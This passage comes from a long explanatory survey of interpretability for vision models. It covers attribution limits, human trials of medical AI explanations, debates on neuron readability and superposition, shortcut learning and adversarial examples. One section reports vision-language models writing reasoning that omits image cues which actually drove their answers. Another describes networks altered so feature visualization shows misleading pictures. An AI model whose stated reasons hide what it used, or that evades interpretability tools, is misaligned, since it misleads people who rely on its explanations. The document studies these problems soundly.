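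| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Share | If the value rises slightly above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Output falls |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Output stays the same |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Output rises |

The feature gets the same share in A, B and C, but these networks respond to it in opposite ways or not at all. In D, the feature gets no share, although D's output depends on it. The proof generalizes this by showing that, for any network, it is possible to construct another that behaves identically near the image but differently near the baseline, so that the feature gets any chosen share.

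Now suppose a user looks only at the shares and decides whether the network depends on the watermark. Let sensitivity be the probability of a correct "yes" on the least favorable network that does depend on it, and specificity the probability of a correct "no" on the least favorable network that doesn't. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the shares and answers "yes" 90% of the time has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10%. No way of reading the shares can guarantee a better combination.

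The assumptions are mild. The feature must be able to vary around its actual value, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user asks about, and the possible networks must include functions made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the last condition. But the guarantee must hold for every network someone could build, and gradient descent may rarely produce networks like B or D, so defenders of SHAP can reasonably object that a worst case is weak evidence about typical networks.

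Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for one very simple class of functions, with a coefficient drawn at random, the sign of the share is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image datasets, and compared the shares with what happened when they changed a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, did better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

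The image result is weaker than it sounds because each feature was a single pixel. People don't usually use heatmaps to find out what a single pixel does, and a method that fails at this could still pick out the right region. The theorem, however, also applies to groups of features.

It also leaves several routes open. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behavior exactly. If the change in question is small enough, the plain gradient is reliable. Grad-CAM and RISE are outside the family because their values don't add up to the output, so the theorem neither condemns nor supports them. And a user can always skip the shares, change the feature and run the network again. For a network whose output can't change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the chance of finding a dependence with n random changes. In their example, the dependence is an output change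 of more than 1% when the feature changes by up to 5%. For one feature, their formula gives

sensitivity = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five runs are enough for 92%, with no false alarms. Testing ten pixels that could interact would take about 20,000 runs, and that number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Direct testing therefore works well for a user who already suspects the watermark, but it can't narrow down which of 50,000 pixels to suspect, which was the purpose of the heatmap.

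### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to what the network used. A mark on a scan can point a doctor to a tumor even if the network's score came from something else. A faithful heatmap may still be no use to people who can't work out what it means.

In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 people and four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet. In one task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes of an image and had to pick the correct class, which they found hard. In another, they saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They tended to believe the explanation even when the network was wrong. Because ProtoPNet is an inherently interpretable model, this finding counts against some of Rudin's alternatives as well as heatmaps.

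*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter test: people studied a classifier's decisions with heatmaps, then had to predict its decisions on new images without them. Heatmaps helped when the classifier confused huskies with wolves because of the background, the problem Ribeiro and colleagues had given their students. They also helped people learn how a classifier told leaves apart, which most people can't do themselves. They didn't help people predict mistakes on ImageNet photographs, apparently because knowing where the evidence was wasn't enough. Standard faithfulness scores were also poor predictors of which methods helped people.

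Since then, larger trials have tested explanations in medical tasks. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from a network that was right on ten of them. Some saw only the network's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or written reasons from GPT-4V, an older vision-language model.

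| Help shown | Overall change in accuracy | When the network was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every explanation made people follow the network more, whether it was right or wrong, and written reasons had the largest effect. Written reasons did better overall because the network was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same, written reasons would do worse than the prediction alone once the network was right less than about 58% of the time. The overall differences between the four kinds of help weren't statistically significant, but the extra harm from written reasons when the network was wrong was statistically significant.

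The study's 153 primary care doctors had a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. The prediction alone raised the share of correct first answers by 25.8 points, and written reasons raised it by 17.7. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but in the preprint this difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, and medical students who did the same task relied on the network more. But the doctors had named only 11.5% of the diseases correctly without help, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. They also relied on the network more when they saw the written reasons before making their own diagnosis.

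The study, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Xu's summary, in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

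A trial with brain scans suggests that clinicians can also trust AI too little. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on the trial, which was published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans under three conditions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time. Clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Correct advice with marks raised the odds of a right answer by a factor of 1.84, which would raise an accuracy of 80% to 88%, but it didn't significantly shorten reading time.

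That factor compares marked advice with no AI at all, so it combines the benefit of the prediction with the benefit of the marks. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) address the marks more directly in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, an earlier abstract, apparently of the same trial. They report that marked advice made clinicians less likely to reject correct predictions and helped most with difficult scans that showed bleeding.

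The two trials can be reconciled. In both, explanations made at least some people follow the AI more often, which helps clinicians who ignore good advice and harms people who already accept too much. Ignoring advice may be the more common problem among professionals. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covered more than 300 of them in six diagnostic settings, found it more often than excessive trust, though it didn't test explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues gave clinicians prototype explanations for estimates of a fetus's age and found that the effects on trust, reliance and performance varied from one clinician to another.

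Some evidence suggests that explanations help more when they use the profession's own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, found that such explanations improved dermatologists' diagnoses. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists were more willing to adopt a simulated system when it came with explanations, which they considered useful for confirming or challenging its advice. Favorable opinions like these are weaker evidence and aren't enough on their own, since people in the mole example also found the explanations of wrong predictions convincing.

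None of these trials shows that an explanation was faithful. A mark on a brain scan can help a doctor find blood at that spot whether or not the network used the spot to make its decision.

### Written reasons about images

In the skin study, one network classified the mole, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for that classification without access to the network's calculation. Even a medically correct reason could therefore match the network's real one only by luck. When the network mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features in such reasons, but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

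A vision-language model that explains its own answer could do better. To check, researchers change one thing in the image or the question. If the answer changes, they look for that thing in the model's written reasons. Suppose a model calls an animal a camel "because of its hump", but calls it a cow when researchers replace the sand with grass. The model's reasons left out the sand, even though it affected the answer.

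In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) added biasing cues to either the text or the image and examined the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Subtle cues in the image rarely appeared in this reasoning, while explicit cues in the text appeared more often. The same was true of models trained specifically to reason, so writing the reasons before the answer evidently doesn't make them complete.

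The test is better at catching omissions than at confirming that a reason the model mentions affected its answer, because the model may just be giving the reason people usually give. Finding out whether the hump mattered requires editing it out of the photograph and asking the model again.

Some of the models also reasoned correctly toward one answer and then abruptly gave another. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest treating these switches as a warning of hidden bias, because a reader can spot them without knowing what the bias is. This warning is absent when a model makes up a consistent argument for the biased answer.

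## Does a neuron in a vision network have one meaning or several?

A model's written reasons can leave out what the model used, so it would be better to read the reasons from its neurons. That is simplest if each neuron responds to one kind of thing. If neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers first have to find other units, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and then show that the network uses them. In 2020, two examples from InceptionV1 convinced much of the field that neurons do mix unrelated things. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had presented those examples concluded that the team had misread both.

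### The original evidence

Neuron 4e:55, in one of InceptionV1's later layers, responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether a subtle property shared by cats and cars might explain this, but rejected the idea because feature visualization produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Superposition offered another explanation for why one neuron responds to both cats and cars. They would share it only because they rarely appear together, so the overlap causes few errors. Cats might just as easily have been paired with ships, so the pairing would reveal almost nothing about how the network groups objects.

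One odd neuron could also result from poor training, so the circuit that spreads a car feature over several dog neurons was stronger evidence. The team assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature.

In a made-up example of how the recovery could work, three dog neurons each respond to a different breed with an activation of 1, and a car activates all three at 0.5. A later neuron adds the three activations and subtracts 1.2. One dog gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which ReLU replaces with zero, while a car gives 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. The later neuron therefore detects cars, although none of the dog neurons does so alone. If no later neuron combines the activations this way, the network doesn't use the information about cars in them.

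### V shapes and frontal poses

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, withdraws both examples and argues that people can read most neurons directly. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

Under the new account, 4e:55 detects V shapes. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report in the Chinese technology press, says the neuron is activated by images such as the pointed faces of foxes, bursts of flame, the pointed fronts of cars, and the V-shaped jets of water from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels push its value in the negative direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so later layers receive the same zero for a wheel as for anything else that fails to activate the neuron. The negative direction still helps researchers work out what the neuron's weighted sum measures.

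The flames and fireboats are the most convincing evidence for the label "V shape", since nobody who thought of 4e:55 as a neuron for cats and cars would have expected them. But V shapes also occur in shirt collars, roofs and tree branches, and if most of these leave the neuron inactive, the label is too broad. Even if an activation of 4e:55 has one meaning in terms of geometry, a researcher still can't tell from it whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

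Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team studied the car circuit by using automated agents to trace gradients and cut connections one at a time. The team concluded that the "dog" neurons detect an object that faces the camera and has matching left and right sides. The car signal passes through these neurons to later circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata says that no later neuron decodes the combination as a hidden car.

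This weakens the 2020 account more than the V shapes do, because storing something in superposition is pointless unless something later retrieves it. It concerns only one circuit, but so did the original evidence. Cammarata never saw another example and knows of no other published one.

### Why the pictures misled people

Leiphone's report attributes both mistakes to feature visualization. Any detail that raises a neuron's activation can appear in the synthetic image. Because the training images contain so many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur often raise the activation slightly, even for a neuron that responds mainly to shape. Cammarata's team therefore adjusted the method so that the synthetic image activates the network along the same path as real photographs do.

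Other researchers had already shown how badly the method can fail. Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, altered networks so that feature visualization produced pictures unrelated to what a neuron normally does. Their trick depends on a detector s that is 0 for natural photographs and 1 for synthetic images. In simplified form, the altered neuron computes

output = ReLU(a − K·s) + ReLU(t − K·(1 − s))

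where a is the neuron's original activation, t is the activation of some unrelated neuron, and K is a large constant. Suppose a = 3, t = 2 and K = 100. For a photograph, the first term is 3 and the second is zero, so the neuron behaves as before. For a synthetic image, the first term is zero and the second is 2. Feature visualization starts from random noise, which counts as synthetic, so it produces a picture of whatever activates the unrelated neuron.

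Nobody had tampered with InceptionV1 in this way, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process synthetic images quite differently from natural ones in many layers. Cammarata's adjustment tries to correct this problem. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualization can guarantee a correct understanding only for very restricted kinds of function, which do not include deep networks in general.

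This history weakens the new account as well as the old one. Skilled researchers saw no common property in pictures from the best method available in 2020, but one of them saw a V in pictures from a better method in 2026. The tests that cut connections in the car circuit are stronger evidence than the pictures, because they measure how the neurons affect the rest of the network.

### Retraining the network

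Researchers used to think that people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, according to Leiphone. Cammarata suspected that the architecture was the reason and trained a network of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements meant to help deep layers learn. Cammarata rates 99% to 100% of the neurons in this network's last layer as easy to interpret, and anyone can browse them online. Leiphone gives ConvNeXt as an example of the newer designs, a convolutional network in which each block adds its result to a running sum instead of replacing what came before.

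Better tools explain some of the improvement, since Leiphone reports that the original InceptionV1 also looks much clearer with them. They can't explain all of it, because the deep layers were still messy when Cammarata retrained the original architecture.

A second experiment varied the size of the newer network over a 300-fold range. Cammarata found readable neurons at every size, although the smallest networks should have had the most confusing neurons if superposition occurs when networks run out of them. Small networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, while large networks had separate neurons for particular kinds.

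The third experiment, which Leiphone describes, constrained a single layer much more tightly. Cammarata reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No connection bypasses this layer, so everything later layers receive must pass through those ten neurons. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten separate curve detectors, and two others covered the many varieties of round shape.

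These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of neurons always makes networks combine unrelated things. The smaller versions of the whole network test this idea better than the squeezed layer does, because their later layers had to fit dogs, cars and furniture into fewer neurons. The squeezed layer's curves in ten orientations are closely related, so merging them may barely affect the network's performance. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition, by contrast, the features were unrelated and rarely active.

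### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to things that seem to have little in common. Cammarata explains most of these with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to more things during training, each building on an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

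Leiphone illustrates the idea for images with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields, and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron incoherent, although each step between them made sense.

Superposition and recursive generalization predict different ways for such a neuron to develop. If features share a neuron only because they don't interfere, a new one could appear at any time and be unrelated to the others. If the neuron instead develops by recursive generalization, each new feature should resemble something that already activates it. Cammarata now follows neurons through training and reports this second pattern in every case examined. Even the least interpretable neurons in the retrained InceptionV1 had expanded to features related to those they already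 detected.

People are good at finding connections after the fact. They can link flowers to broccoli in a few plausible steps, but they might also be able to link bicycles or bread to broccoli. The explanation would be more convincing if observers could predict what else a neuron responds to before seeing it, or if they found connections much less often between randomly chosen pairs of things.

### Whether sparse autoencoders create the tangle

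If neurons are already readable, a sparse autoencoder may be unnecessary. Cammarata objects that researchers who use one start from a second model's approximation of the network and usually ignore the original. Leiphone's report suggests that the superposed features researchers have found may be artifacts of the autoencoder. In Cammarata's tests, these features responded to a several times broader range of inputs than the original neurons did.

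An autoencoder could combine concepts that a network represents with separate neurons. Suppose one neuron detects cows, another detects grass, and both have an activation of 1 for a cow in a pasture. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each neuron needs two features of strength 1, so its penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds the same activations with a strength of 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. If most cows stand on grass, training will favor this single "cow on grass" feature.

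The strongest counterevidence comes from InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports extra curve detectors that fill gaps between the orientations single neurons detect, and an artifact would be unlikely to fill them so precisely. The network seems to represent some orientations with combinations of neurons, which nobody could have found by examining the neurons one at a time. The paper's fur boundary detector fits both accounts, because Cammarata could describe the fur as an offshoot of the original neuron's function.

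### What the critics dispute

The essay drew enthusiastic praise and sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

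Potts's objection seems too harsh for the vision results, which include retrained networks and a circuit that others can check. Hilton is right that labeling neurons is different from understanding what a network does with them. The earlier study of ten curve detectors took months, even though their main function was obvious at first glance. Even if every neuron in a network had a clear label, researchers would still have millions of weights to explain.

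Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Whether a neuron seems readable depends largely on how researchers treat its weak activations. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its causal effect, and that the inputs that activate it less strongly are often very different from those that activate it most. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on one image in a thousand and 0.5 on one image in ten. The strong activations contribute 0.01 to its average and the weak ones 0.05, so a label based on the strong ones would miss five-sixths of its total activity.

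Cammarata acknowledges that the proportion of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on where researchers set the threshold for weak activations and on what they count as one thing. Cammarata argues that the exact proportion matters less than why some neurons respond to several things. Cammarata also says that the findings are not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

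Much of the follow-up work concerns language models. In a preliminary audit of one, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative directions separately and estimated that about 90% of these directions have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, describe the neurons of language models as predictable and easy to summarize. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports a less encouraging result from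 23 models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

### Asking people to predict what a feature responds to

Researchers have also tested whether people without special expertise can understand a network's units. In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants the images that activated a unit most and least, then asked them which of two new images would also activate it strongly. They tested 80 units in each of nine networks and found that more capable networks were not necessarily easier to interpret. In later work, they automated the test and traced most of the differences between networks to a minority of units that were very hard to interpret, which they linked to superposition.

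Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that the original test is flawed because people can answer by elimination. If the images that activate a unit least show corn, and one of the new images also shows corn, the other is probably the right answer. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Without elimination, participants should have been right 50% of the time, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

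In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ViT-B/32 exceeded its new baseline by more than 26 points, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The 2023 scores are therefore a poor guide to which network is easier to interpret.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which elimination doesn't help. They applied the tasks to six vision transformers, two trained on labeled images (ViT-S and ViT-B) and four foundation models. For each network, they trained a sparse autoencoder on its final representation of ImageNet photographs. They then picked one random image from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that mattered most to a classifier's decision about it.

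Participants studied a synthetic picture of what activates the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the second, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed attention and comprehension checks.

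The clicks needed a careful scoring rule, because some features are active over most of an image and others only in a small spot. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and p_μ the share with a value below the heatmap's average. For a click above the average, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ)

If 70% of the pixels are below average and the clicked pixel ranks above 85% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A matching formula gives clicks below the average a score under 0.5. The table multiplies these scores by 100.

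Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches the parts of the photographs where the feature is most active, as measured by CLIP. Its chance level is 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

| Network | Training | Location score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
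| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B is the fair comparison for the foundation models because it is about the same size, and it beat all four on location, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are small in absolute terms but larger relative to chance, since ViT-B is 0.083 above the chance level and SigLIP only 0.063. The networks ranked in broadly the same order on the location task when the researchers scored the clicks with a different heatmap method.

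Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features and agreed least on how to describe them.

The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features were. Networks whose features were active in small regions scored higher on location (a rank correlation of 0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This makes sense because people can more easily locate and name a feature confined to a wheel than one spread over half the picture. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on location.

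Networks also did better when they grouped things into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. Matching people's finer judgments, such as how similar two butterfly species are, made no clear difference.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and the networks' performance on three vision tasks, and concluded that networks don't have to become less interpretable to become more capable. Six networks are too few to establish that. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, which would be substantial if they held up in a larger sample.

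The design may also favor the networks trained on labels. The researchers trained the autoencoders on ImageNet photographs and chose features that mattered for sorting those photographs into ImageNet's categories. A network trained to produce category names is likely to have features that people can name, at least in its final layers. Foundation models learn from captions or from the images themselves, so their features may reflect distinctions that have no short name.

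### Why the two sets of results are hard to compare

Cammarata finds nearly every neuron readable, but Colin and colleagues find that the most widely used vision networks are harder to read than an ordinary classifier. Both findings can be true because Cammarata examined neurons, while Colin and colleagues examined features from sparse autoencoders, since they considered neurons too mixed to compare. If Cammarata is right that autoencoders produce coarser features, the autoencoders may have caused some of the difficulty that Colin and colleagues' participants had.

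The activations also came from different places. Colin and colleagues took theirs from the final output of transformers, a running sum that every layer adds to. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers need to compress information in this sum but not in their neurons, where interference between features would cause too much noise. If so, neurons could be readable even in a network whose final output is in superposition.

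The judges also had different tasks. Cammarata spent many months on the neurons, with new tools and teams of agents, and decided which explanations were good enough. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study spent 10 to 13 minutes on the whole experiment, and the location task scored them on images they hadn't seen before. An expert can notice a V shape that a beginner would miss, but the DINOv2 result shows that people can feel sure of an explanation and still be wrong. A score on new images is therefore better evidence that a neuron is "easily interpretable" than one person's rating.

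Both sets of results are consistent with training on labels making a network easier to read. ViT-B was trained on labels, and Cammarata's retrained network used the same data as InceptionV1, photographs sorted into named categories. CLIP, SigLIP and the DINO models were not trained on such labels, so a readable successor to InceptionV1 is weak evidence that their neurons are readable too.

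## Do networks respond to the object or to what usually accompanies it?

Even a neuron with one clear meaning can detect the wrong thing, such as the grass under a cow instead of the cow. Pearl and others expect training to produce such mistakes. Researchers measure how common they are mainly by keeping the object and changing its surroundings.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports how ClarifAI, a commercial image recognition service, labelled photographs of cows. The service returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow in a pasture, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

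### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

It is easy to find a few photographs that fool a network, so Beery and colleagues built a systematic test from camera traps, which take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background barely changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. They used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained Inception v3 to recognize 15 kinds of animal in images from ten of these places, then tested it on images taken at the same places on other days and at nine new places.

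| Test images | Error at known places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The same kinds of animals appeared in similar proportions overall, so the higher error must come mostly from something about the places. The error still more than doubled at the new places when most of the scenery was cropped out, so scenery may not be the only cause. However, the crops kept some of the ground and vegetation, and the new places also had different lighting, cameras and camera angles. The experiment therefore shows that the network learned something specific to the places, but not what it was.

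In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds to test the influence of backgrounds on classification. Networks could often name the object's class from the background alone. With the most misleading background for each object, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of the pictures. More accurate networks tended to depend on the background less, an early sign that better training reduces the problem.

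Biologists face more difficulty in distant regions, because the species there are also new to the classifier. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region. They propose finding the animal with a general detector and then training a classifier on a smaller set of local photographs. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a new wildlife classifier on the 2018 images together with photographs from the Serengeti.

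### A cat with an elephant's skin

Even a network that ignores the background may not recognize an animal the way people do. Geirhos and colleagues proposed in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) that convolutional networks rely more on an object's texture than on its overall shape. They pointed out that a network limited to small patches can still classify ImageNet images well, so training on ImageNet does little to make a network combine the patches.

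Researchers tested whether networks rely on shape or texture by making pictures in which the two conflict. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin, a bear made of aluminum cans and an airplane filled with clock faces. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's answers and 22% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. For three other networks, the share ranged from 17% to 43%.

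They then retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which the styles of paintings replaced the original textures. The same architecture now classified images by shape 81% of the time, so much of its bias toward texture had come from the training images.

Relying on an elephant's skin is a different fault from relying on grass, because the skin is part of the elephant and a network that uses it does respond to the object. Such a network would identify elephants correctly in a pasture, in a zoo or on a beach, but it would fail on a statue of an elephant, which people recognize easily.

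### COVID-19 X-rays and the marks of a hospital

In medical images, the accompanying cue can have nothing to do with the patient's body. Early in the pandemic, researchers often built training sets from X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks trained this way in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. They measured the probability that a network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was above 0.99 on new images from the training sources but fell to between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from other hospitals.

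Heatmaps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the image edges and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and it altered the letters. Swapping the letters between images changed the networks' output. This is stronger evidence than the heatmaps, as a similar test was for the source tag on the horse pictures.

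Testing at another hospital revealed these networks' shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it won't reveal every shortcut. If hospitals everywhere X-rayed their sickest patients in bed and the others standing up, a network that detected whether a patient was lying down would do fairly well at every hospital without detecting the disease.

### Why gradient descent favors shortcuts

The cow and camel classifier used the background rather than the animal because the background was the more reliable cue. A network can also rely on a shortcut that is no more reliable than the object if the shortcut is easier to detect. A single early filter can detect the color of grass, which may fill half a picture, whereas the network has to assemble an outline over many layers.

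To see the effect in numbers, suppose that shape and background both match the label in every training photograph, but the background has values of +1 and −1 while the fainter shape has values of +0.1 and −0.1. With the logistic loss, each step of gradient descent changes a weight by

step size × (label × cue) × 1/(1 + e^(yz))

where y is the label and z is the score. The last factor is the probability the classifier still gives to the wrong answer. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the classifier improves.

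With a step size of 1 and both weights starting at zero, the classifier is 99% sure of the right answer after about 100 steps. By then the background contributes 4.55 to the score for a cow on grass, and the shape contributes 0.05. A cow on sand gets a 1% probability of "cow". The last factor has fallen to 0.01, so each further step changes the weights by only a fiftieth as much as the first did. If every photograph had a plain gray background, the same procedure would reach 99% from shape alone, but it would take about 10,000 steps. When the background is informative, it lowers the loss so quickly that almost no gradient remains for learning the shape. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) call this "gradient starvation".

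A few training images of cows on beaches should push a network somewhat toward learning what cows look like, because its loss on those images stays high if it relies on the background. But a large network can instead memorize these few exceptions, for example by the shape of a particular cloud.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case. The researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. When the researchers shuffled the vehicles among the test pictures, the trained networks were as accurate as before. When they shuffled the digits, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

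In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied how well each of two cues predicted the label and how easily a network could extract that cue. Deep networks tended to rely too much on the easier cue, even when the other predicted the label better.

### Adversarial examples and patterns people don't see

Networks can rely on visible cues such as grass and hospital letters, but adversarial examples suggest that they also use cues people can't see. An adversarial example is an image altered to make a network give a wrong answer, usually by changes too small for people to notice. People usually make one by keeping the network's weights fixed, using backpropagation to find how each pixel affects the score for the wrong class, and changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score.

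The nudges can be tiny because there are so many of them. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a classifier computes one weighted sum of these values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing each value by one brightness level out of 255, always in the direction that helps "cow", raises the score by

150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9

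That would raise the cow and camel classifier's score for a camel on sand from −5.14 to +0.76. The probability of "cow" would rise from 0.6% to 68%, though nobody could see a difference.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial alterations to an image work because they add patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had treated networks' sensitivity to these alterations as a defect unrelated to what the networks had learned.

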